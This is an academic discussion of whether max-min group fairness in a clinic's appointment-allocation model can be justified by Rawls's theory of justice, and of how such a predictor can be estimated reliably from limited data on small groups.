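A clinic that gives up 18 true positives under max-min needs to explain why the group it serves worst should come first. Researchers who favour max-min often take their explanation from the American philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members. But Rawls was writing about a society's main institutions, and extending his argument to a rule for sharing out appointments takes several steps.

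### The original position and the difference principle

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) looks for fair principles to govern the "basic structure" of a society, meaning its constitution and its main economic and social arrangements. He imagines people choosing these principles in an "original position", behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics, politics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, aims in life or attitude to risk. Each tries to do as well as possible and takes no interest in how the others fare. Nobody can design principles to suit their own case, so he argues that whatever they agree to is fair.

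He thinks they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience. The second has two parts:

- Fair equality of opportunity: people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into.
- The difference principle: social and economic inequalities must be to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged.

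The basic liberties take precedence over fair opportunity, which takes precedence over the difference principle.

Rawls illustrates the difference principle with entrepreneurs and unskilled workers. The principle allows entrepreneurs to have better prospects if this encourages them to do things that help the workers, and if narrowing the gap would leave the workers worse off. He measures prospects by "primary goods", which any rational person wants whatever else they want, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth.

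### From citizens to classifiers

A researcher who applies the difference principle to prediction has to replace almost every part of it.

| | Difference principle | Max-min predictor |
|---|---|---|
| What society or the clinic chooses | Basic institutions | An allocation rule from F |
| Who comes first | The least advantaged social position | The group with the lowest benefit |
| What counts as benefit | Expected primary goods over a lifetime | True-positive rate, or true positives per member |
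| Limits on the choice | Equal liberties and fair opportunity | Capacity and the function class |

Shah and colleagues base their "Rawls classifier" on two conditions. Pareto efficiency requires that no group could do better without another doing worse. The "least-difference" principle allows a gap between groups if narrowing it would harm another group or fail to help the worst-off. They cite social choice results showing that, under reasonable assumptions, any solution that meets both conditions maximises the minimum. This argument doesn't depend on the original position, but it assumes that groups are the parties that matter and that error rates measure how well they are doing.

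*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) instead derives priority for the worst-off by combining the original position with Abraham Wald's maximin rule, under which a person facing uncertainty chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls did not want the difference principle to depend on that rule. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he called them "two very different things" and offered reasons for the principle that don't rely on the rule. In his book he avoids the name "maximin" for the difference principle, partly because it might suggest that his main argument assumes an extreme fear of risk.

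*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) points out that the difference principle is about how well off people are in absolute terms, not about gaps between groups, and this part of Rawls's view carries over well to max-min. When separate cutoffs aren't possible, the clinic accepts a gap between A and B under max-min because closing it would hurt B. Rawls accepts the gap between entrepreneurs and workers for the same kind of reason. In this respect, max-min is closer to the difference principle than a requirement of equal rates is.

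### One decision among many

Rawls focuses on the basic structure of society because it deeply affects people's lives from birth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* adds that the institutions in this structure are necessary for social cooperation. No society could last without rules of property, a way to settle disputes and some form of family. A clinic's booking rule is not necessary in this way. Rawls also thinks it is a mistake to require every transaction to be just in isolation, and would judge the whole system of rules instead.

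A true-positive rate in one clinic is a poor measure of anyone's life prospects. Members of B might be poorly served there but have higher incomes and better schools than members of A. Rawls also leaves health care out of his main argument by assuming that everyone's physical needs fall within a normal range.

The clinic also differs from Rawls's society because its 140 places are a fixed stock. Rawls assumes that social cooperation increases what there is to share, so larger rewards for some can raise everyone's prospects. The difference principle is therefore not about "shuffling about a fixed stock of goods". Rawls uses the term "allocative justice" for dividing given goods among particular people with known needs. If those people did not produce the goods and have no prior claim to them, he considers it natural to go by need, or even to maximise total satisfaction. This view is closer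 to the total objective than to max-min. However, his description only partly fits a clinic whose patients paid for the appointments through taxes or insurance, since they may well have prior claims.

Supporters of max-min can reply that predictors are no longer isolated. If lenders, employers, schools and clinics all use models with poor data on the same group, the combined effect could shape its members' lives as deeply as property law does. This is a good reason to apply Rawls's principle to the combined effect, but it doesn't follow that every predictor should be max-min. A government might do more for B by paying for better schools and letting the clinic find 58 positives instead of 40. Rawls allows the same flexibility in education, where society may give more attention to its most gifted students if this improves the long-term prospects of the least favoured.

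### Fair opportunity comes first

A further difficulty is that Rawls gives the basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity priority over the difference principle, and Shah and colleagues leave both out. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) observes that it is unclear how Rawls's first principle, which covers liberties such as freedom of speech, would apply to machine learning at all.

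Fair opportunity is easier to apply, at least when the places are jobs or university admissions. A positive is then someone who would do well, so equal true-positive rates give equally capable candidates the same average chance in every group. This resembles what Rawls requires for people born into different classes. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, interpret his order of priority as a two-step procedure. The decision-maker first rules out every distribution with unfair opportunities, then uses the difference principle to choose among the rest.

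Rawls puts fair opportunity first. If fair opportunity means equal true-positive rates, this order makes no difference when the clinic can use a separate cutoff for each group, because the clinic arrives at the same rule either way. Without separate cutoffs, following the order strictly would mean levelling down, because a decision-maker who insists on equal rates first could not move to the max-min rule, even though both groups would do far better under it.

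Rawls accepts a similar result for careers. He grants that closing some positions to certain groups might make everyone better off, including the people excluded, but he would still forbid it. The excluded people would lose the chance to develop themselves through demanding work, which he regards as one of the main forms of human good. This is a serious reason when the places are jobs, but it has little force for medical appointments, which patients want for their health.

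### The worst-served group and the worst-off people

Rawls suggests identifying the least advantaged by income and wealth, for example as everyone with less than half the median. The clinic identifies its worst-served group by how many positives it finds in each group, so the two methods can pick out different people.

Suppose B consists of wealthy patients who usually see private doctors, whose records never reach the clinic. The model would predict badly for B, and under max-min the clinic would move 60 appointments from the poorer patients in A to B. In the American health records described earlier, patients who had delayed care or struggled to pay for it had more missing diagnoses, so the worst-served patients were also disadvantaged in other ways. A clinic would have to check whether that is true of its own patients.

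Groups also contain people in very different circumstances. Hertweck and colleagues note that most theories of distributive justice compare individuals. Rawls instead compares representative members of social classes, but he defines those classes by how well off people are. Machine learning researchers have often taken a principle about individuals and replaced "individual" with "group", which Hertweck and colleagues call the "naive" approach. A rule that raises the lowest group average will ignore the worst-off people if they belong to a group that does well on average. Hertweck and colleagues direct this criticism at the criterion of Martinez and colleagues, which Diana and colleagues also used, and add that Martinez and colleagues gave no moral justification for it.

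The clinic can't avoid the problem by applying max-min to individuals. At least 60 of its 200 positives will go without a place under any rule, so the clinic can't improve the worst outcome any person faces. If it instead maximised the lowest chance of a place, it would hold a lottery among all 10,000 people and find about 3 positives. The objective is useful because it compares groups, so the use of groups needs its own justification.

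Hertweck and colleagues argue that no real decision-maker achieves the ideal distribution among individuals, and that comparing groups shows whether the failures fall more heavily on some people than on others. They call such a pattern "structural injustice". For example, suppose six people earn hourly wages of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. In one case, group A's members earn 10, 30 and 50, and group B's earn 20, 40 and 60. In another, B's members earn 10, 20 and 30, and A's earn 40, 50 and 60. Under both maximin and leximin among individuals, the two cases are equally good. If the groups are equally able and motivated, the second case looks much less fair.

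They therefore recommend two separate checks. For someone who accepts maximin, the first measures how well the worst-off 5% of individuals do. The second tests either whether members of each group are equally likely to be in that 5% or whether the worst-off 5% of each group do equally well.

In the wage example, the naive approach also gives the right answer, because the lowest group average is 30 in the first case and 20 in the second, but it fails when wages are spread more widely within one group than another. The example also suggests a better defence of the rate version. If the ideal is that every positive gets an appointment, each missed positive is a failure, and comparing true-positive rates shows which group has a larger share of its positives missed. But this comparison alone doesn't justify max-min. Hertweck and colleagues mostly test for equality, and also consider the minimum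 rates that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose.

### Merging and dividing groups

The result also depends on how the clinic defines the groups. If the clinic merges two groups, the new group's true-positive rate is an average of the two old rates, weighted by their numbers of positives, so it can't be lower than both. A rule that finds at least 20% of the positives in every small group therefore finds at least 20% in any group made by merging them. But a rule that finds 20% in a merged group may find less in one of the original groups, so dividing groups can make the requirement stricter.

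Suppose B's members live in two towns. North has the 200 people who score 0.20 and 2,000 of those who score 0.005. South has the 800 who score 0.05 and the other 2,000 who score 0.005. Each town contains 50 positives. When the clinic compares only A and B, all of B's 100 places go to people in North, and nobody in South gets one.

If the clinic treats the towns as separate groups, raising the true-positive rate by one percentage point takes 2 places in A, 2.5 in North and 10 in South. With 140 places, it can reach a rate of 140/14.5, or about 9.7%, in all three. The table shows the rate version's results for this division and three others.

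| Groups that the clinic compares | Found in A | Found in North | Found in South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group containing everyone | 50 | 8 | 0 | 58 |
| A and B | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| A, North and South | 9.7 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 19.3 |
| Each person as a separate group | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

Max-min is the same as the total objective when there is a single group, and becomes a lottery among everyone when there are 10,000 groups of one person each. Dividing B helps South but halves the number of positives found in B as a whole. Dividing B at random would not change the best achievable minimum, and it makes no difference under proportional fairness either.

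Rawls also had to decide which groups to compare. He points out that a society contains not only farmers but dairy farmers and wheat farmers, and that no workable theory could consider every such position. He therefore uses a few broad "starting places", mainly levels of income and wealth, and adds sex, race or culture when basic rights are unequal along those lines. He admits that any definition of the least favoured group is somewhat arbitrary, but he chooses these positions because they affect people throughout their lives. A researcher who compares whatever groups a dataset happens to record can't rely on that reason. A clinic could follow Rawls's example by choosing its groups before it sees the results and explaining why those divisions matter.

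### Harsanyi's objection

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi objects that under the difference principle even a tiny gain to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to everyone else. He imagines a doctor with two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. The difference principle favours the cancer patient because he is worse off, and Harsanyi thinks this is clearly wrong.

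A max-min predictor would instead give each patient a 50% chance of getting the drug, if each patient were the only member of their group and both counted as positives. But Harsanyi's general point applies in full. When the clinic had perfect information about group A and none about group B, switching to max-min found about 2 more positives in B and 98 fewer in A.

Harsanyi also argues that people in the original position would not choose the difference principle. Someone who cared only about the worst possible outcome would refuse an excellent job in Chicago because the flight might crash. He thinks a rational person behind the veil would assume an equal chance of being anyone in society and would choose the arrangement with the highest average well-being. In the clinic, that person would have a 0.58% chance of being a positive who gets a place under the total objective and a 0.40% chance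 under max-min. They would therefore choose the total objective if all true positives are equally valuable.

Rawls objects to using probabilities in the original position when there is no evidence for them. Harsanyi replies that maximin also relies on a judgement about probability, and a much less reasonable one, because people who follow it act as if the worst outcome were almost certain. Whoever is right about whole societies, Rawls's objection is weak in the clinic, because a patient who knows only that each group has 5,000 members has good evidence that the chance of being in B is one half.

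Rawls gave another answer in his 1974 paper, which Harsanyi discusses in a postscript to his article. Rawls wrote that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and does not apply to how a doctor should treat patients or how a university should treat students. Harsanyi responds that his examples don't depend on scale, since a whole country must also decide whether its scarce medical staff should treat the patients who would benefit most or those who are most hopelessly ill. He asks how many people must be involved before a different moral principle applies.

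Rawls doesn't need to name a number, because he distinguishes a society's basic institutions from decisions made within them. Even a very large hospital would not be a basic institution. The national example is harder for him, since a country's health system could well be one. His book gives a partial answer. He expects extreme trade-offs to be rare, because when better-off people stand to gain a great deal, there will usually be some way to help the worst-off as well. Taxes can redistribute gains in income, but a clinic can't give a patient in group B part of the benefit of an appointment given to someone in group A.

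Rawls's reply to Harsanyi doesn't help someone who wants to use Rawls to defend a max-min predictor. If the reply succeeds, it does so by excluding clinics and universities, which are typical places to use such a predictor. If it fails, Harsanyi's objection stands.

Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals, not about a technical question in decision theory. Rawls's version of the original position expresses autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal concern for the sum of everyone's interests. A supporter of max-min could therefore argue directly that nobody in B should have to accept worse prospects so that people in A can gain more, instead of claiming that rational, self-interested people would choose max-min.

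Rawls makes a similar argument from Kant's principle that we should not treat people merely as means. Harsanyi answers that refusing someone a resource they had no prior right to is not using them. Even if it were, he adds, giving absolute priority to someone's minor need would treat a person with a greater need even worse. This second point is strong when the clinic has to pass over many patients in A to find one more in B, but weaker when the numbers are close.

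### Extra weight without absolute priority

Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that a large enough benefit to someone better off can outweigh a smaller one to someone worse off. Rawls describes a similar view, in which a person's further gains count for less as they move ahead of others, and grants that it may at first seem more plausible than his own. Shah and colleagues call their max-min objective "prioritarian", but it gives the worst-off group absolute priority, which is stronger than the extra weight that prioritarianism gives.

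A prioritarian maximises the sum of g(uₖ), where uₖ is person k's well-being and g is a function that rises more and more slowly. Alpha-fair rules apply the same idea to groups when α is above zero. Prioritarians usually apply it to individuals, as Chen and colleagues do, so a patient's weight depends on how badly off they are, not on their group's results. If the benefit of an appointment is equal for every positive and small compared with their overall well-being, the clinic can multiply each person's risk by their weight and rank everyone on a single list.

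Suppose everyone in B is equally badly off and everyone in A is equally well off. If a benefit to someone in B counts twice as much, a score of 0.20 in B is worth 0.40, which is still less than 0.50, so the clinic divides its places as it would under the total objective. If the benefit counts three times as much, the score is worth 0.60, and all 140 places go to B. The clinic finds 28 positives there and none in A. In a real population, people's circumstances would vary within each group, so the change would be more gradual, but there would still be no reason to expect equal true-positive rates.

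This approach avoids several of the problems with max-min. A tiny gain for the worst-off group can't outweigh an unlimited loss to everyone else, wealthy patients with poor records get no extra weight, and redrawing the groups changes nothing. However, the clinic would have to find out how badly off each patient is and decide how much extra weight to give them. People who agree that the worse-off should count for more may disagree about how much more.

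### When the label fits

The term "Rawlsian" would be more accurate if a government were designing admissions to all of a country's public schools. Admissions would affect children's prospects for life, and the government could define the groups by family income. It would first secure fair opportunity, then choose the policy that most improved the lifetime prospects of the poorest children. True-positive rates would help show who was being overlooked, but the policy with the highest minimum rate would not necessarily be the best.

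For a single clinic, the label correctly describes the form of the objective, which is to make the lowest benefit as high as possible. It doesn't specify which groups to compare or how to measure their benefit, and it isn't a reason to accept 30 fewer true positives in A for 12 more in B. The clinic has to defend those choices with its own reasons, such as that patients in B are not to blame for the gaps in their records.

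## Whether the max-min predictor can be found from data

So far, we have assumed that the clinic knows exactly how likely each patient is to benefit from an appointment. A real clinic has to estimate this from past patients, and it often knows least about the group that max-min is meant to help.

One way to look for the max-min rule is to fit a risk score and then choose a threshold for each group. Another is to train a rule within F while giving more weight to whichever group is doing worst. The computing is usually manageable either way. The harder problem is that a small or poorly documented group may have too few known positives to show how well a rule works for it.

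### Searching for thresholds

OxonFair, the software by Delaney and colleagues, searches for thresholds. It starts from a trained model and a validation set, which consists of people with known outcomes whom the model did not see during training. For the max-min objective, the search works as follows:

1. Sort the people in each group from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Go down each list, keeping running totals of positives and of everyone else. At any threshold, these totals are the group's true positives and false positives.
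3. Combine each threshold for one group with each threshold for the others, and use the totals to calculate the selection rate and the lowest true-positive rate.
4. Discard the combinations that select too many people, and keep the one with the highest minimum.

The clinic could request all this in one line:

`.fit(gm.recall.min, gm.pos_pred_rate, 0.014, greater_is_better_const=False)`

The first argument is the quantity to maximise, the lowest recall of any group. The next two limit the share of people selected to 1.4%, and the last marks this limit as a maximum.

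With n people, k groups and T thresholds per group, the search takes at most on the order of T^k + n log n steps. Sorting takes n log n steps, and checking every combination of thresholds takes T^k. Recounting everyone for each combination would take nT^k steps. The number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of groups. In a test that enforced demographic parity on census data, the search took 0.04 seconds for two groups and 43 seconds for five.

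Finding the max-min predictor doesn't require the full search. The clinic can pick a target true-positive rate, use the running totals to find how many places each group needs to reach it, and add these up. If the sum is more than 140, the clinic lowers the target. Otherwise, it raises the target. Halving the range of possible targets 20 times in this way gives the answer to within about one part in a million, and extra groups add little work.

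The clinic's running totals show a different problem:

| Group | Threshold | People at or above it | Positives among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 100 | 50 |
| A | 0.10 | 500 | 90 |
| A | about 0.002 | 5,000 | 100 |
| B | 0.20 | 200 | 40 |
| B | 0.05 | 1,000 | 80 |
| B | 0.005 | 5,000 | 100 |

With 300 places, the best combination serves the top 100 people in A and the top 200 in B, and the lowest true-positive rate is 40%. With 140 places, B's top 200 don't fit, so every permitted combination gives B no places. A lottery among people at the threshold raises the lowest true-positive rate from zero to 20%. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that lotteries can improve on single thresholds for equalized odds, and describe an extension that adds lotteries. Most real scores take many more values than the clinic's, so ties usually matter less.

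### Reweighting the groups during training

A clinic that can't use separate thresholds, or must use a short checklist, has to look for the best rule within a narrower F. The game in *Minimax Group Fairness* by Diana and colleagues does this for the highest group error. Its steps are:

1. Give each group a weight equal to its share of the data.
2. Fit the rule in F with the lowest weighted sum of group errors.
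3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(ηεᵢ), where εᵢ is the new rule's error in group i and η sets the size of the adjustment.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then choose at random among all the fitted rules, with equal probability.

Diana and colleagues prove that (ln K)/(2ε²) rounds are enough to bring the highest error of K groups within ε of the best possible. For two groups and an ε of 0.01, that is about 3,500 rounds. For ten groups and the same ε, it is about 11,500. The number of rounds grows much faster as ε shrinks than as groups are added.

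The proof assumes that step 2 always finds the best rule, which is realistic for linear regression. For yes-or-no classification, there is no efficient general method for finding the best rule, so Diana and colleagues used approximations in their experiments.

For the clinic, the error in step 3 would be the share of a group's positives that the rule misses. The game also needs a capacity limit, and the simplest way to add one is to fit only rules that fill exactly 140 places. This is easy if F includes every rule based on score and group. Because the groups have equal sizes and base rates, the clinic can then multiply each person's score by their group's weight and select the top 140.

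For a class such as checklists, it may be easier to penalise each place a rule uses, with the same penalty μ as in the dual problem. A second algorithm by Diana and colleagues keeps every group's error below a chosen bound. After each round, it raises a group's weight if the group's error is above the bound and lowers the weight, though never below zero, if the error is below. The clinic could adjust μ in the same way, raising it when a rule selects more than 140 people and lowering it when a rule selects fewer. Each fitted rule would then maximise the weighted true positives minus μ for every place used.

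However, this second algorithm meets its limits only approximately. With an ε of 0.01, the clinic could exceed its 140 places by 100. The proven worst-case bound for that precision is about 250 billion rounds, though the algorithm may need far fewer in practice. Filling exactly 140 places in every round is safer where it is possible.

Instead of making the random choice in step 4 once for the whole year, the clinic should average the rules and hold a lottery within each group. In its version of the game, 60% of the rounds give every place to B, so drawing one round's rule for the year would give A a 60% chance of getting no appointments.

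### Sampling from the worst-off group

*Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that avoids both the random choice and fitting a complete model in every round. In each round, the method measures the current model's loss for each group on a fixed comparison set, draws a new example from the group with the highest loss, and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the loss on that example. The final model uses the average of the parameters from all rounds.

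If the loss is convex, as in logistic regression, the gap between the worst-group loss and its best possible value shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. A faster version, which reweights the groups and uses all the data in every round, shrinks the gap in proportion to 1/T. In a test on survey data about drug use, these methods and those of Diana and colleagues and Martinez and colleagues all reached a worst-group loss of about 0.589, though the choice between them could affect the time needed.

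None of these methods limits how many people the model selects. After each adjustment, the clinic could set a cutoff that selects exactly 140 people, find the group with the lowest true-positive rate at that cutoff, and draw the next example from that group's positives. But the true-positive rate at a fixed capacity is not a convex function of the model's parameters, so the convergence proof would no longer apply. The proof would still apply if the clinic trained on logistic loss and added the cutoff at the end, but this would change the goal, because the group with the highest loss may not be the one with the lowest true-positive rate.

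Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, develop both training and adjustment methods for classifiers without access to a person's group. Their theory covers limits that are linear in each group's counts of correct and incorrect decisions. A capacity limit has this form, but they apply the theory to equal-rate requirements, not to max-min fairness.

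If a clinic is allowed to use separate thresholds for each group, searching for the best thresholds is usually better than reweighting the groups in training. Delaney and colleagues report that flexible models already tend to predict about as well as possible for each group, so reweighting changes little. The clinic still has to divide the places between the groups, and thresholds control that directly.

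### Too few positives to measure

Suppose a rule finds 20% of B's positives, and the validation set includes 20 positives from B. The estimated rate has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. With 100 positives it is 4 points, and with 400 it is 2. At a base rate of 2%, getting 100 positives would require the clinic to know the outcomes of all of the roughly 5,000 people in B.

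With 20 positives, there is about a one in five chance that the rule will appear to find 10% or less. If the estimate is 10%, the clinic will think that a place in B finds 0.1 positives instead of 0.2. It will then give about 23 places to A and 117 to B, and will actually find 11.7 positives in A and 23.3 in B, so the minimum falls from 20 to 11.7. If the estimate is 30%, the clinic will give too many places to A, but the minimum will fall only to 17.5.

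The minimum of several noisy estimates is biased downward. If two groups both have a true rate of 20% and each estimate has a standard error of 9 points, the lower estimate will average about 15%. With four such groups, the expected shortfall is 1.03 standard errors, so the lowest estimate will average about 11% (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026, *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*).

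Octadion and colleagues met this problem in conformal prediction, where a model gives a set of possible answers that should include the right one with a stated frequency. They simulated a method that was valid for all four groups, with a target of 90%. In the lowest group, the sets included the right answer 84.2% of the time on average when the two smallest groups had 13 calibration examples each, and 88.0% when they had 250. Because a valid method can seem to fail its worst group, they report the average over the groups as well as the minimum.

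Searching for thresholds biases the estimate upward instead, because the clinic keeps the thresholds that look best on its validation set, and some look best by luck. The two biases may not cancel, so the clinic needs to measure the result on a third set of patients.

Standard margins of error can also mislead in small groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) tested the usual formulas for them in simulations that compared two models' AUCs within subgroups. The formulas were quite inaccurate for the smallest subgroups and more accurate from about 200 members upward. The paper suggests shrinkage, which usually means pulling a small group's estimate towards the overall average. Two hundred members of B would include only about four positives, so the clinic would need far more than 200 to estimate a true-positive rate.

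### Fairness that disappears on new data

A model can fit its training data so closely that it makes no mistakes on it. Every group then has a true-positive rate of 100%, so a training method that requires equal rates has nothing to correct. Delaney and colleagues showed this with the Fairlearn package and three models on default settings. The gap in true-positive rates between groups was 0% on the training data for all three, but on new data it was 8.8 points for a decision tree, 7.5 for a random forest and 11.8 for a third model that predicted complications after heart attacks. When they instead used validation data to set a separate threshold for each group, the gaps on new data were between 1.1 and 3.3 points.

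The researchers were testing their own software, and they removed some men from the heart-attack data to create a disparity. They also note that careful tuning can prevent much of the overfitting. But *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) found the same kind of gap between training and test data in every fairness method it tested on neural networks, especially when there was little data.

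Delaney and colleagues also compared thresholds with a variant of the sampling method by Abernethy and colleagues. They divided men and women in census data by high or low income and compared the lowest accuracy in any subgroup. With the sampling method, it was 85.2% on the training data but 77.9% on new data. With thresholds chosen on validation data, it was 79.1% on that data and 80.5% on new data. This result comes from one dataset, and neither method had a capacity limit, but it supports choosing thresholds on people the model has not seen.

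A small group makes this advice hard to follow, because every positive in the validation set is one fewer for training. In one test, Delaney and colleagues set thresholds on the training data for three racial groups in COMPAS, a set of records on American defendants. They required the gap in true-positive rates to be below 2.5 points. On new data the gap was 10.5 points, which was smaller than the 15.1 points before the adjustment but still far above the limit met in training.

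### Setting thresholds without new labels

A calibrated score reduces the need for a separate set of known outcomes. Bachmat and Livni Navon treat each person's outcome as drawn at random with the probability given by the score, and apply the fairness rule to these simulated outcomes. The clinic can therefore choose its thresholds from its current patients' scores, without collecting new labels or setting aside any of B's scarce positives.

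The clinic still needs past outcomes to make the score calibrated, and an error there carries over into the thresholds. Bachmat and Livni Navon's Theorem D.4 limits the damage. Without errors, a max-min rule selects no larger a share of the group with the fatter upper tail than of the other group. If the calibration error in each group is at most α, and the groups' true positives per member differ by at most ε, the first group's selection rate can be higher by at most

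(α + ε) / t_min,

where t_min is the lower of the two thresholds.

Dividing by t_min matters most when the threshold is low. At a threshold of 0.01, it takes 100 places to find one more positive, so an error of 0.001 true positives per member can shift a selection rate by up to 0.001/0.01, or 10 percentage points. This upper limit is only a rough guide, because the proof counts α once, but the errors in the two groups could point in opposite directions, which would double the figure.

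A shift of 10 percentage points is possible only in a large programme, such as one that screens a fifth of the population for a rare disease. The clinic's lower threshold is 0.20, so the same error could shift a selection rate by only half a percentage point. But that is 25 people in B, which has only 100 places. When outcomes are rare, a small calibration error can still be large compared with the benefit the clinic is trying to equalise.

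Fitting a score and then choosing thresholds need not give a worse result than training a rule directly. Bachmat and Livni Navon cite a proof that a "multicalibrated" score, one calibrated across a collection of groups or functions, can be adjusted to do as well as the best rule in F, apart from the score's calibration error. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives a number of labelled examples that is enough for multicalibration. That number rises steeply as the permitted error shrinks, but only logarithmically with the number of groups.

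Even with perfect calibration, the two groups' results can differ in a particular year. With 40 places for A and 100 for B, the clinic expects to find 20 positives in each group, but the counts have standard deviations of about 3 and 4. In more than a third of years, it would by chance find at least five more positives in one group than in the other. An auditor who saw only one such year would have little reason to change the thresholds.

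### How much data the worst group needs

Diana and colleagues prove that the gap between a group's error in the sample and its true error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of that group's sample size. The guarantee for the worst group therefore depends on the sample size of the smallest group. Thousands of extra records from A would not help the clinic measure its results in B.

The groups can still share the cost of learning a rule. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, summarise earlier proofs that bringing the worst group's error within ε of the best possible takes about

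(d + k) / ε²

labelled examples in total, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here k is the number of groups, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the function class is. Learning each group separately would multiply d by k instead of adding the two.

If some rule makes no mistakes in any group, ε² in this formula becomes ε, which greatly reduces the number of examples needed. With a single group, most of that reduction remains when the labels contain a limited amount of random error. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that with several groups, such error makes about k/ε² examples necessary, unless learning each group separately takes fewer, because the learner has to test its rule in every group. Directly testing whether an error rate is 25% or 26%, for example, takes on the order of 10,000 examples per group.

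These results concern classification error, so they apply only loosely to the clinic. The clinic can use only positives to estimate a true-positive rate, and at a base rate of 2% it has to label about 50 people to find each one.

*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) extends the theory to large collections of overlapping groups. Its method relies on a routine that searches weighted data for the best pair of a group and a rule, and in general no method can use substantially fewer examples. But the guarantee only limits each group's excess error multiplied by the group's share of the population. With an ε of 0.01, a group with 5% of the population could have an error rate 20 percentage points above the best possible for it. A number of examples that looks sufficient may therefore give only a weak guarantee for a small group.

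How the clinic measures inequality also affects how much data it needs. Than (2026) proves in *No-Free-Fairness* that learning from limited data can create a gap between groups even when a perfect rule exists for everyone. Strict limits on the ratio of the groups' errors can require exponentially more examples as the target error falls, but methods that limit the difference between the errors avoid this. Max-min compares the groups' levels of benefit rather than their ratios, so this data requirement doesn't directly apply to it.

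The clinic can improve its chances of finding the max-min predictor by choosing which outcomes to check. According to *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025), most earlier methods treat this problem as a game between a player who chooses the rule and one who chooses the mixture of groups. Such methods can draw examples in rounds, using each round's results to decide how many to take from each group next. If the clinic can confirm the diagnoses of 1,000 more patients, it should usually choose most of them from B, because it has the least information about that group and an error in the minimum is most likely to come from there.
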